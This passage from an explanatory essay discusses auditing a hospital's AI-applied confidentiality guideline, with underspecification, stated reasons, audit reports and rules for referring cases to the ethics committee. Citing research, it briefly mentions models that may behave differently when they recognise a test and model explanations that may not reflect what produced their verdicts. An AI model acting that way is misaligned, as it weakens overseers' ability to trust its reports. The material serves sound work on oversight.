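These bounds assume that the right verdict on each case stays the same. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) makes a similar assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift, to bound a model's risk on a population that differs from the one its data came from. The assumption may fail at the hospital. If the statute also fines hospitals that warn too late, the committee may become more willing to disclose, and the text could then be wrong on familiar requests too. Asking the committee to decide a few old files again would show whether its view has changed.

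### Models that score alike and behave differently

A similar problem occurs in trained machine-learning models. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the model's random starting point. The resulting models did about equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data, but they often differed on stress tests, which use cases designed to probe particular behaviour. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

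They distinguish this problem from one in which a bad rule fits the data. For example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions had learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the data, so another model trained on the same photos would probably use them too. The hospital's archive could contain a similar pattern. If staff sent a file to the legal department only when they already expected to disclose, a drafting model might write a rule about legal referrals. That rule would fit the archive but would be useless for new requests that nobody has yet reviewed.

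D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test that the hospital could adapt. The auditor can compare error rates between groups of requests, measure the error rate on a changed population, or alter one detail of a request and check whether the verdict changes as it should. Most shift probes are of the third kind and don't need a sample of future requests. Once the new law is in force, the hospital can also draw a random sample of the requests it receives.

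### When accuracy drops suddenly

Performance can drop abruptly rather than gradually as cases become less familiar, so probes close to familiar cases may not warn of trouble further away. Barman and colleagues (2026) found such a drop when they trained small language models to add numbers of up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
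|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits, with help in lining up columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The figures are the shares of sums that the models got exactly right. The rule for addition is the same at every length, yet a high score on familiar lengths was little guide to accuracy on sums two digits longer. Even the model that had help lining up the columns lost more than half its accuracy between the near and far tests. An auditor should therefore test at several distances from the checked cases and be wary of claims about cases beyond the furthest one tested.

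The models were small, and the strongest current ones are far more capable. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that tools or training on intermediate steps could extend the range. Their results are a reason to look for sudden failures, but we can't use them to predict where a modern assistant would fail on confidentiality requests.

### What carries over to a written text

Anyone who reads the hospital's draft guideline can see that it mentions harm and not the law. A model trained on the archive might rely on harm, on the law or on some mixture, and nobody could easily tell which.

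There is also evidence that a text can settle questions that examples leave open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

But the text may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed. The hospital can test this by running the drafting model ten times with the files in different orders. If some drafts mention harm and others mention the law, the files did not determine which one the text would mention. If all ten mention harm, that may reflect a prior assumption in the model that hospitals care about harm, rather than anything in the files.

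The findings about sudden failure apply more directly to the reader, which is itself a trained model. Barman and colleagues also gave models a step-by-step rule for addition in the prompt and asked them to show each step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy still fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones. Even on the five-digit sums, it followed the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 right answers. An assistant could likewise reach the right verdict on familiar requests without applying the guideline's conditions, then go wrong when its habits and the guideline lead to different verdicts. Near and far probes should therefore test the reader even where the guideline's wording is clear.

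### When the committee does not know either

The further a test case is from the committee's experience, the less reliable the committee's verdict may be. Suppose a brain implant detects signs of a violent impulse days before the patient is aware of it, and the police ask the hospital for the data. Members may not know whether the patient has confided anything, or what it would mean for him to consent. They could still vote, but the result might depend on who spoke first.

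The auditor can estimate where the committee's verdicts stop being reliable by having members decide each probe separately, then again some weeks later. They might agree about patients aged seventeen and fifteen, begin to disagree at twelve, and reverse several of their answers about the implant. It would be a mistake to count a mismatch on the implant request as an error in the text, or to change the guideline to fit a verdict that may not last. Running the reader on such requests is still useful because it shows the committee what the assistant would do.

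Flexible wording may help in these cases. Dong and colleagues point out that some ambiguity lets legal rules adapt to circumstances nobody could have fully specified in advance. The phrase "serious harm" might cover a new kind of danger that a list of injuries would omit. However, the reader would then be deciding what counts as serious harm, and the committee can't check that decision because it has no reliable verdict on such an unfamiliar request.

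Shift probes are also a finite set of cases, so many rules still fit them. Suppose the committee decides all sixteen combinations of the four features, but every patient is an adult. Adding a fifth feature, whether the patient is a child, creates sixteen new case types with no verdicts. The number of rules that fit every verdict is then $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, the same as the number of four-feature rules before the committee had decided anything. Most of those rules are far-fetched, and a few well-chosen probes about children would rule out many of the plausible ones. But those probes will hold some other feature constant, perhaps that every patient is alive, and the auditor has to judge whether that feature matters too.

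## Check the reasons and the text as well as the verdicts

The committee could decide the sixteen new case types involving children one at a time, or it could settle them all at once by saying, "We treat a child's file exactly like an adult's." Such remarks are evidence about the committee's rule, and they can rule out rival rules that no number of archive files would tell apart.

### Asking why

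Harm (H) and legal permission (L) coincide in every archive file, so verdicts on those files can't show which one the committee cares about. Suppose the auditor picks a file in which the committee told the police about a threat, and asks the committee why. "Because he might have killed her" favours the draft, while "because the statute lets us" favours the rival based on the law. The auditor doesn't need to write a new case to get this evidence.

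How much the reply tells the auditor depends on how likely each kind of committee would be to give it. Suppose a committee that follows danger would mention danger 80% of the time, and one that follows the law would mention it 10% of the time. With $R_H$ for the draft and $R_L$ for the rival, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_H \mid \text{reason})}{P(R_L \mid \text{reason})} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \frac{P(R_H)}{P(R_L)}.$$

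The reply multiplies the odds in favour of the draft over its rival by eight. Another verdict on an archive file would have left those odds unchanged.

When members give danger as their reason, their answer does little to distinguish the draft from the version that requires both harm and legal permission. They may leave out the law because they take it for granted, just as they don't mention that the patient is alive. The auditor can then ask, "Would you have told the police if the law forbade it?" This is a shorter form of the brother request, so the auditor should treat the answer as a verdict on a hypothetical case.

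The auditor should also ask members separately, since a doctor and a lawyer may have agreed on the file for different reasons.

Researchers have tested the value of reasons on machines that learn from examples. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that learns from a person's choices between a large red box and a small blue one. The person always prefers the large red box, so size and colour explain the choices equally well. Their method adds a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Software represents the robot's movement as a list of numbers $\phi$ and the reason as a direction $\psi$ in the same space, then splits off the part of $\phi$ that lies along the reason:

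$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

Training pushes the system to explain the person's choice by this part and not by the rest, which might include colour. In tests with the colours swapped, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the comparison methods.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to pick the odd one out of several objects. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained only with rewards mostly chose by colour. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning a single feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85%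 of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the others.

Even one sentence can change how a model generalises from its training examples. In a toy experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model was trained on worked maths problems with the final answer in a box. It mostly didn't box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When the training examples also included the sentence "I put my final answer in a box", the model boxed its answers to other questions too. That sentence states a policy without justifying it, and part of its effect comes from a model's tendency to act consistently with what it has just written. Still, the boxed examples fitted both a rule for maths problems and a rule for all questions, and the sentence led the model to the broader rule.

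### Requirements that hold across cases

The committee can also commit itself to a pattern in its verdicts. Suppose it agrees that none of the four features ever counts against disclosure. Then if it would disclose in some case, it would still disclose if harm became likely, the law came to allow disclosure, the patient consented or the recipient became able to prevent the harm. Only four of the 256 rules that fit the forty files meet this requirement.

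The files did not settle the eight case types in which exactly one of H and L is present. Four of them include consent. The committee discloses with consent even when H and L are both absent, so it must also disclose when one is present. In two more, the patient has not consented and the recipient can't prevent harm. The committee refuses such requests even when H and L are both present, so it must also refuse them when only one is. The last two types are the brother request and the fraud request. The requirement allows either verdict on each, which leaves $2^2 = 4$ rules: the three versions of the guideline, and the rule that accepts either harm or legal permission, which a hurried auditor missed when choosing among the three versions.

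However, the committee may accept a requirement too quickly. For example, a patient might agree that her brother can have her new address when he is the person likely to kill her flatmate. The danger then counts against disclosure because the recipient is its source, and none of the four features records this. Before relying on a requirement, the auditor should show the committee the most awkward example anyone can find.

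Under many requirements, a feature must make no difference. If the auditor added the type of surname as a fifth yes/no feature, there would be 32 case types and $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Requiring that surnames never matter cuts this back to 65,536.

It also gives the hospital a test that needs no reference verdicts. The auditor runs a request through the reader, changes the patient's name and runs it again. If the verdict changes consistently over repeated runs, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the committee would have decided. A computer can do this for thousands of requests overnight. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

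A guideline that says "never disclose" would pass every test of this kind, so these tests can reveal errors but can't show that the verdicts are right. Names are also sometimes relevant, since a caller who shares the patient's surname may be a relative.

### The same verdicts on different grounds

A reader can match the committee's verdicts for reasons the committee wouldn't give. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 500 short moral items, 100 from each of five areas. Three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items.

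People and models who judged an everyday act wrong also chose one or more principles it violated from a list of ten, which included avoiding harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one person chooses harm and honesty and another chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The researchers used a similar list for excuses people give for not doing their duty.

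| Overlap in principles | Between people | Between people and models | Between frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The gap between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest. Two people choose different grounds almost as often as a person and a model do, partly because the same act can be harmful, dishonest and disrespectful. The figure of 0.35 also includes four smaller open models, so it may understate how closely the strongest models match people. The people came from a pool of only five with similar cultural backgrounds, so another pool might give a different gap. The result still shows that a model can match most of people's verdicts without choosing the same grounds, but the study did not test whether the model would reach different verdicts on new cases.

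The kinds of ground the models chose are more revealing than the average overlap. When people classified excuses, they most often chose "irrelevant to the duty", at 37.9%. The frontier models most often chose "morally wrong", at 57.0%. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. To separate these two grounds, a test could use a driver who refuses to pay because his sister lent him the car. Someone who thinks ownership has nothing to do with tolls would reject this excuse too, but a reader that had objected only to the theft might accept it.

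The hospital could have its reader give a reason for each verdict. If the committee keeps mentioning danger and the assistant keeps mentioning legal duties, the auditor has good cause to try the brother request, even though all forty verdicts match. A second model would be a poor substitute for the committee, because frontier models tend to choose the same reasons as each other. Machidon and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

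### Imitative generalisation

People can also judge how plausible a text is before anyone compares it with the verdicts. While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano based a proposal for training AI systems on this idea, and Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. The new, unlabelled photos include huskies on grass. One rule that fits the labels is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half has a lot of white pixels. A neural network may well learn the rule about pixels. People find that rule absurd, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect the name of a breed to describe the dog.

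The method uses that expectation in three steps:

1. Search for a text that people find plausible and that also predicts the known labels.
2. Give people the text and have them label a random sample of the new photos.
3. Train a model on those labels and have it label the remaining new photos.

The model never has to work out for itself what a husky on grass looks like, because people have already labelled some using the text. Write $z$ for a text and $D$ for the labelled photos, each consisting of an image $x$ and its label $y$. The search looks for

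$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_{\text{prior}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

The *prior*, $P_{\text{prior}}(z)$, is the probability that people give the text before they see the labels. The other term, the log likelihood, sums the log probabilities that someone following the text would assign to the known labels. People can't rate every possible text, so models learn to imitate their ratings. Adding the log prior to the log likelihood is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule again, with people's expectations as the prior.

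In the hospital's case, suppose a reader assigns a 95% probability to each verdict that agrees with a text, and five of the forty files are disclosures without consent. The priors in this table are invented.

| Text | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft, based on harm | 0.3 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| The same with the law in place of harm | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −4.4 |
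| The draft, with a bizarre exception for unseen cases | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −2.1 | −15.9 |
| Disclose only with consent | 0.2 | −1.6 | −16.8 | −18.4 |

The verdicts are strong evidence against the text that people found plausible but that contradicts five files. They don't distinguish between the other three texts, so the odds among those stay the same as the prior odds. These are 300,000 to 1 for the draft over the bizarre version, but only 3 to 1 for the draft over the version based on the law.

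Imitative generalisation therefore deals with underdetermination by adding a human prior. This works well for rejecting rules that nobody would hold, but its choice among sensible rules is only as good as the raters' knowledge of this committee. If the raters assume that hospitals care most about danger, but this committee defers to the law, the method will select the wrong text.

Once the members have recorded their verdicts, they are the best people to rate the draft, and they could accept, reject or amend each clause. A member might object that a statute sometimes justifies disclosure when nobody is in danger, which would raise the fraud request without anyone having asked her about it. Since people readily endorse principles they have barely thought about, the auditor should show each clause with a borderline case. If a member accepts a clause but rejects what it implies, she may reconsider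 either one. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of adjusting principles and judgements to each other reflective equilibrium.

One could also keep several texts and weight them. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) does this for statistical models. A language model supplies the prior over candidate models, the data adjust their weights, and the final prediction averages over all of them. The runner-up still affects the prediction, but for the hospital, a prior from a language model would bring back the assumptions built into the drafting model about what matters to hospitals.

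### Texts too long or too strange to judge

People can give a useful prior only for a text they understand. Barnes calls the method a research proposal with serious open questions, several of which concern the text. The text may be too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time. Searching for a good long text is also hard, because software can't improve words through the small numerical adjustments used to train a neural network. Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that language may be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Describing everything a vision model has learned about images would take an enormous text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions that would help a person understand protein folding.

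One alternative is to let people examine a neural network that has notes on what its parts do. But a note can be wrong without affecting the score. If someone labelled the part that detects snow as a husky detector, the network would do just as well on the original photos. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that this part doesn't respond to ears, tail or coat.

A confidentiality guideline is much easier to put into words than protein folding, but its length can still cause trouble. If a guideline has 300 independent clauses and a member is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 5% sure that they are all right, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Clauses also interact. Consider these three:

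- Tell the police about every threat to someone's life.
- Tell the patient before disclosing anything.
- Never warn a patient if doing so would put someone in danger.

Any two of the three clauses can be satisfied together, but not all three when a patient has threatened to kill his brother and would act as soon as he learned that the hospital was calling the police. A committee that approved the clauses one at a time, or even in pairs, could miss this conflict. Members should therefore read the whole text and also apply it to some cases.

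### How far to trust simplicity

If two texts fit everything the committee has said, the shorter one is usually better. The committee can check it more thoroughly, and it has fewer clauses for readers to interpret differently. These practical advantages aren't evidence that the committee's judgement is simple. A real committee may have separate views on genetic results, dead patients and fifteen-year-olds because it adopted each view after a different scandal or court case.

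What is simple for a learning system may also differ from what is simple for a person. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained without explanations preferred colour because it was the easiest feature for them to use. That preference was not evidence of which feature the researchers wanted. David Lewis's natural properties were meant to stop simplicity from depending on the observer, but they didn't settle the choice between harm and law.

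A preference for simplicity should at least give way quickly to evidence. Suppose the auditor thinks a rule with one particular exception is a fiftieth as likely as the same rule without it, and that one verdict in twenty is a slip. Each independent verdict that fits only the rule with the exception multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. After one such verdict, the simple rule is still ahead by 50 to 19, but after two, the rule with the exception is ahead by 361 to 50, or about 7 to 1. If nobody has checked a case to which the exception applies, the simple rule stays ahead by 50 to 1, entirely because of the auditor's initial assumption.

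### General wording can hide a conflict

A text can also seem plausible and simple because it is vague. AI-written texts may be especially prone to this because models are good at writing general criteria. Zhu and Lazar studied MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written grading criteria. The philosophers' instructions were to write criteria that most good analyses of a dilemma would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument.

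Three AI judges checked whether criteria met this requirement. On average, they passed 80.8% of the criteria written by 14 models and 59.6% of those written by people. All three judges had written some of the criteria, so they may have favoured wording like their own. But two of them gave other models' criteria higher marks than their own, and all three ranked the human criteria last.

The researchers then had one model rewrite the human criteria that failed, and another review the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of the 13 models they graded rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion was whether an answer described the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version was whether it addressed the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. This is probably fairer for grading,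 because a good answer needn't mention precedent. But if the hospital wanted to know how that philosopher thinks, the rewrite would have removed a useful clue.

A hospital guideline could lose information in the same way. "Weigh the seriousness of the danger, the patient's wishes and the legal position" is more general than the draft, and every member would probably sign it. A capable reader using it might also match the verdicts in all forty files. But members who disagree about the brother request could all accept that sentence, so their approval is not evidence of which rival is right. The auditor should check that each clause the committee approves gives the reader a definite verdict on the separating cases.

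Models can still help by suggesting considerations to ask the committee about. The criteria written by three frontier models covered 84–89% of the content of the human-written criteria. In a set of 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, 11 models together contributed 5,748 points that the human lists lacked, while the human lists had 2,542 that the models' lists lacked. But 36% of the points found only in the human lists concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 15% of those found only in the models' lists. For a journalist unsure whether to write about a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, one human criterion included the possibility that someone else would write the article anyway. The auditor should therefore record the committee's specific remarks in the committee's own words before a model summarises them.

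### When a stated reason is a rationalisation

People sometimes decide first and find a respectable reason afterwards. A committee that simply follows the law might say it acted to save a life because that sounds better. This makes stated reasons weaker evidence, but they can still be useful. If such a committee would mention danger 40% of the time instead of 10%, a reply that mentions danger multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 8. The reply is worthless as evidence only if both kinds of committee would be equally likely to give it.

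The auditor can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If danger was the reason, removing only the danger should change the verdict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this idea by training AI models to name each supposed cause of their behaviour together with a counterfactual experiment, a changed version of the situation that shows whether the cause mattered. For the hospital, the experiment is often a separating case, so the auditor still needs cases but can use the stated reasons to decide which ones to write.

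A reason should also help someone predict verdicts that they couldn't have predicted without it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies this standard to rules that models state about their own behaviour. When training made one model's behaviour fit its own vague rules, even an observer who hadn't seen the rules predicted it more accurately (78.5%, up from 73.0%), so little of the improvement came from the rules themselves. The hospital could have a nurse guess the committee's verdicts on twenty new files before and after hearing its reasons. If her score rises from 14 to 18, the reasons probably helped. A reason as vague as "We balanced everyone's interests" probably wouldn't raise her score.

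Reasons also need interpreting, as Kripke's sceptic would point out. "Somebody might have been killed" doesn't settle whether a small risk is enough, or whether a threat of suicide counts. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that an explanation written by one model often led other models to the same answer, but they advise caution in using such explanations to gain new insights. Even so, the committee's remark is plainly about danger and not about a statute, which is enough to favour one of those rivals over the other.

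Sometimes a reason and a verdict conflict outright. The committee might say that only danger matters, then refuse the brother request because disclosure would be illegal. The auditor should show the members both statements and ask which one they want the guideline to follow, rather than assume that the verdict reveals what they really think and the reason was an excuse. They may have forgotten to mention the law, or they may decide on reflection that the refusal was too timid.

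## Report what the audit supports and return uncovered cases to the overseers

Suppose the committee refuses both the brother request and the fraud request. The hospital revises its guideline to match, so that without consent the assistant may disclose information only if serious harm is likely, the law allows disclosure, and the recipient can prevent the harm. The auditor tests the revised text on 300 random requests that nobody involved in writing it has seen, and finds no mismatch. The auditor must now tell the hospital's managers, some of whom will read only one sentence, what this result shows.

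### What to put in the audit report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for AI models in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the comparisons. A manager who doesn't know which model applied the guideline, or with what instructions, can't tell whether the audit result covers the assistant the hospital is about to switch on.

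The auditor should also state the pass mark and when the hospital chose it, because a pass mark of 1% means little if the hospital chose it after seeing a bound of 1%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires developers to disclose whether they decided before or after running a test how to interpret its score.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose putting the original claim next to the narrower claim that the evidence supports, with the reason for the difference. They designed this for models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, but it works for any audit. The hospital's report could contain these entries:

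| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Disclosure guideline, version 2, final on 2 March 2026 |
| Reader | The hospital's assistant, with one run per request. The appendix gives the exact model version, instructions, question wording and settings |
| Overseers | The seven members of the ethics committee, who gave joint verdicts before reading any draft |
| Case population | All 20,000 written requests that the hospital received in 2025 |
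| Choice of cases | A computer drew 300 at random before drafting began. Nobody who wrote or chose the text saw them |
| Candidate texts | The drafting model wrote twelve. The auditor tested only version 2 on the 300 requests |
| Pass mark | A disagreement rate of at most 1%, fixed before the test |
| Result | No disagreement in 300 requests, after the committee corrected four slips of its own. The upper bound is 1.0%, with 95% confidence |
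| Rivals tested | Three, requiring likely harm, legal permission or both. The committee's refusals in the brother and fraud requests leave only "both" |
| Remaining conflict rate | 0%, because only one of the three rivals survives. Rules that nobody wrote down could still conflict with it |
| Never tested | Telephone requests, patients under 18, patients who have died, court orders, requests from AI agents |
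| Review date | March 2027, or earlier if the text, reader, law or kinds of request change |

The entry about slips makes the result more believable, because a committee is unlikely to give 300 verdicts without a slip. The committee's first verdicts differed from the assistant's on four files. It decided those four again, mixed in with forty others, without knowing which had mismatched, and changed only those four verdicts.

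The summary for managers could then read:

> When this model applies version 2, it disagrees with the committee on at most 1% of the written requests received in 2025 (95% confidence). Of the three rules compared, only version 2 fits the committee's verdicts. The audit did not cover telephone requests, patients under 18, patients who have died, court orders or requests from AI agents, and the assistant should refer these to the committee.

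### What a manager might infer from "passed"

The shorter statement "The guideline passed its audit" is also true, but it could mislead a manager who reads nothing else. The manager might conclude that the assistant makes no mistakes, when the result allows for up to 200 wrong verdicts among 20,000 similar requests. If the hospital merges with a children's hospital, the manager might extend the assistant to the new patients, although the audit included no children. The finance department might replace the model with a cheaper one, reasoning that the guideline passed the audit, not the model.

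*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same mistake in audits of AI companies. A favourable finding about one product can be true and still mislead people who assume it applies to everything the company runs.

Managers can also read the report too pessimistically. If they take it to mean that the assistant gets one request in a hundred wrong, they might reject a good guideline. The 1% is an upper limit, and with no mismatches in 300 requests, the actual rate may be far lower.

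### Which requests to send back

Requests of untested kinds will keep arriving, and the committee can decide them as they come. The assistant should refer a request to the committee if the specifications that have passed every check so far give different verdicts on it. Before the committee decided the brother and fraud requests, the three rules gave conflicting verdicts on 200 of the 20,000 requests expected next year. The hospital could have left the choice between the rules open and referred those requests, about four a week.

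A request should also go to the committee if readers disagree about it. The hospital can run each request through two models, or through one model several times, and refer any that get different verdicts. The threat to burn down an empty workshop would probably be one of these.

The remaining reason to refer a request is that it differs in kind from those the auditor checked. Software can compare recorded facts, such as the patient's age, with the list of what the audit covered. If the difference lies in a fact that nobody records, a model or a member of staff has to detect it.

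It helps to record why the assistant was unsure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system in which the model can answer that either the evidence or the policy is inconclusive. Cases with unclear evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead to policy changes. Similarly, if the hospital's assistant can't tell whether a patient consented, a nurse can probably find out, but if the guideline doesn't cover requests from AI agents, the committee has to decide.

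Some requests can't wait for the next committee meeting. If a patient has threatened to kill someone tonight, the hospital needs a member on call, and a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

### DoubleAgents

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that refers unfamiliar cases to its user. The system schedules seminar speakers by email, guided by short written policies, such as when to send a reminder. In one example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, and no policy covers remote talks. The model that checks incoming messages flags the request and asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system then drafts a reply and adds a policy allowing Zoom when speakers ask for it, so it doesn't have to ask again.

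The new policy goes further than the organiser's answer to one speaker's request. He may have made an exception for a professor he was keen to book, and might refuse a student who asked for the same thing. A hospital that turned referrals into rules in this way would have the same problem. If the committee lets the assistant warn a school nurse about a threat, the new clause might cover school nurses, all school staff or anyone who looks after children. Before adding a clause, the committee should see its wording and decide a case where it and a narrower version would give different answers.

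Ten people tried DoubleAgents with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. They also became more comfortable letting it send most kinds of email without approval, but their comfort barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that these emails usually fall outside the plan or policies. Several valued the system's flags because they could stop checking routine steps closely. Checking less is useful only if the system flags the right cases, which comfort ratings don't measure.

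Two organisers then used the system for three real events, approving every action themselves. Both had rehearsed with simulated versions of their invitees, but the real replies still raised situations they had not anticipated, and they had to keep adjusting the policies.

### Looking for gaps while writing the text

*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool for researchers who sort texts into categories, such as posts that do or don't contain hate speech. The tool searches for difficult cases before anyone relies on the sorting guidelines.

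1. A model labels several hundred texts under the draft guidelines and gives its confidence in each label. Where confidence is low, it explains what the guidelines leave unclear and suggests a rule.
2. Software groups similar explanations, and a second model writes a general description and a rule for each group.
3. The researcher accepts, edits or rejects each rule, and the first model labels the texts again.

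The user study had ten participants, five of whom were co-authors of the paper. Six said the tool clearly identified relevant edge cases and nine thought it might help find new ones, but four worried that it was missing some. Three participants checked 41 sampled cases and found that the tool's descriptions fitted 33. Most descriptions were therefore accurate, but this check can't measure how many difficult cases the tool never flagged.

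The added rules also improved a model's labels on three published datasets. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 on the first, from 0.28 to 0.30 on the second and from 0.03 to 0.33 on the third. The draft for the third dataset had left out so much that the model rarely applied the label. The hospital could run such a tool over its archive before the committee's first meeting, and might learn that the draft doesn't mention patients who have died.

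### How many requests to refer

Reviewing a request takes up the committee's time, but a wrong verdict may cost far more. Let $c_r$ be the cost of a review, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $p$ the probability that the reader's verdict is right. Acting on the verdict costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, so a review is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

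DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the estimates of $p$ are accurate. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the assistant should refer any request on which it is less than 98% likely to be right. If an error about a threat to a child is 50 times worse than that, the threshold is 99.96%, so in practice the assistant should refer all such requests.

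The formula assumes that the committee is always right. If it decides a share $s$ of referred requests wrongly, the threshold falls to $1 - s - c_r/c_e$. An error rate of 5% lowers the threshold from 98% to 93%.

In practice nobody knows $p$ for a single request, so the hospital needs some other trigger. Suppose the reader would get 200 of next year's 20,000 requests wrong, the most the bound allows. A narrow trigger refers 300 requests and catches 90 of the errors, while a broad one refers 2,000 and catches 160. The last two columns give the total burden of reviews and remaining errors, measured in reviews.

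| Trigger | Requests referred | Errors left | Cost if an error equals 10 reviews | Cost if an error equals 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Narrow | 300 | 110 | 1,400 | 5,800 |
| Broad | 2,000 | 40 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Refer everything | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The narrow trigger is best if errors are fairly minor. If they are serious, the broad trigger is best, but it would send the committee about 40 requests a week, and an overworked committee may start approving whatever the assistant suggests.

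A better trigger can reduce referrals without missing more errors. Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a moderation model was wrong from several combined signs of uncertainty. For one moderation model, referrals fell from 331 to 148 out of roughly 900 verdicts, and they report that the trigger still caught the errors. On a harder dataset that included video, some models gained little or nothing.

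The hospital shouldn't let the assistant choose its own threshold for referring cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then asked whether to act or refer. By their estimate, one model would refer most cases only when its accuracy fell below about 53%, while two would refer most cases even at 100%. Without that information, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. Clear instructions can help, since stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

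Models that are equally accurate may also need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer questions about 750 clinical cases and sent low-confidence answers to a reviewer assumed to be right 90% of the time. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

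### Requests that no trigger catches

A trigger for referral is itself a rule, and it can miss cases. For example, the reader discussed earlier wrongly assumes that social workers can't prevent harm. About 20 requests a year come from social workers asking whether a patient has threatened a child. Only one of the three rival rules survives, so no conflict between rules prompts a referral. Keeping all three would not have helped, because each requires a recipient who can prevent the harm, and this reader would refuse under any of them. Other models may share the assumption, in which case they wouldn't disagree with the refusals. The requests also don't look unfamiliar, because the archive already contains some from social workers. The assistant therefore confidently refuses all 20, and the committee never sees them.

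Tests of a trigger have the same limits as tests of a guideline. With the policies in its instructions, the detector in DoubleAgents was right on 93% of 100 test messages, compared with 79% with neither policies nor examples. But a model wrote the messages from just 20 situations, each in five styles, and only ten of those situations needed a flag. If all seven mistakes were missed flags, the detector missed 14% of the 50 messages it should have flagged. *Co-DETECT* also warns that a tool relying on a model's confidence may reinforce that model's biases.

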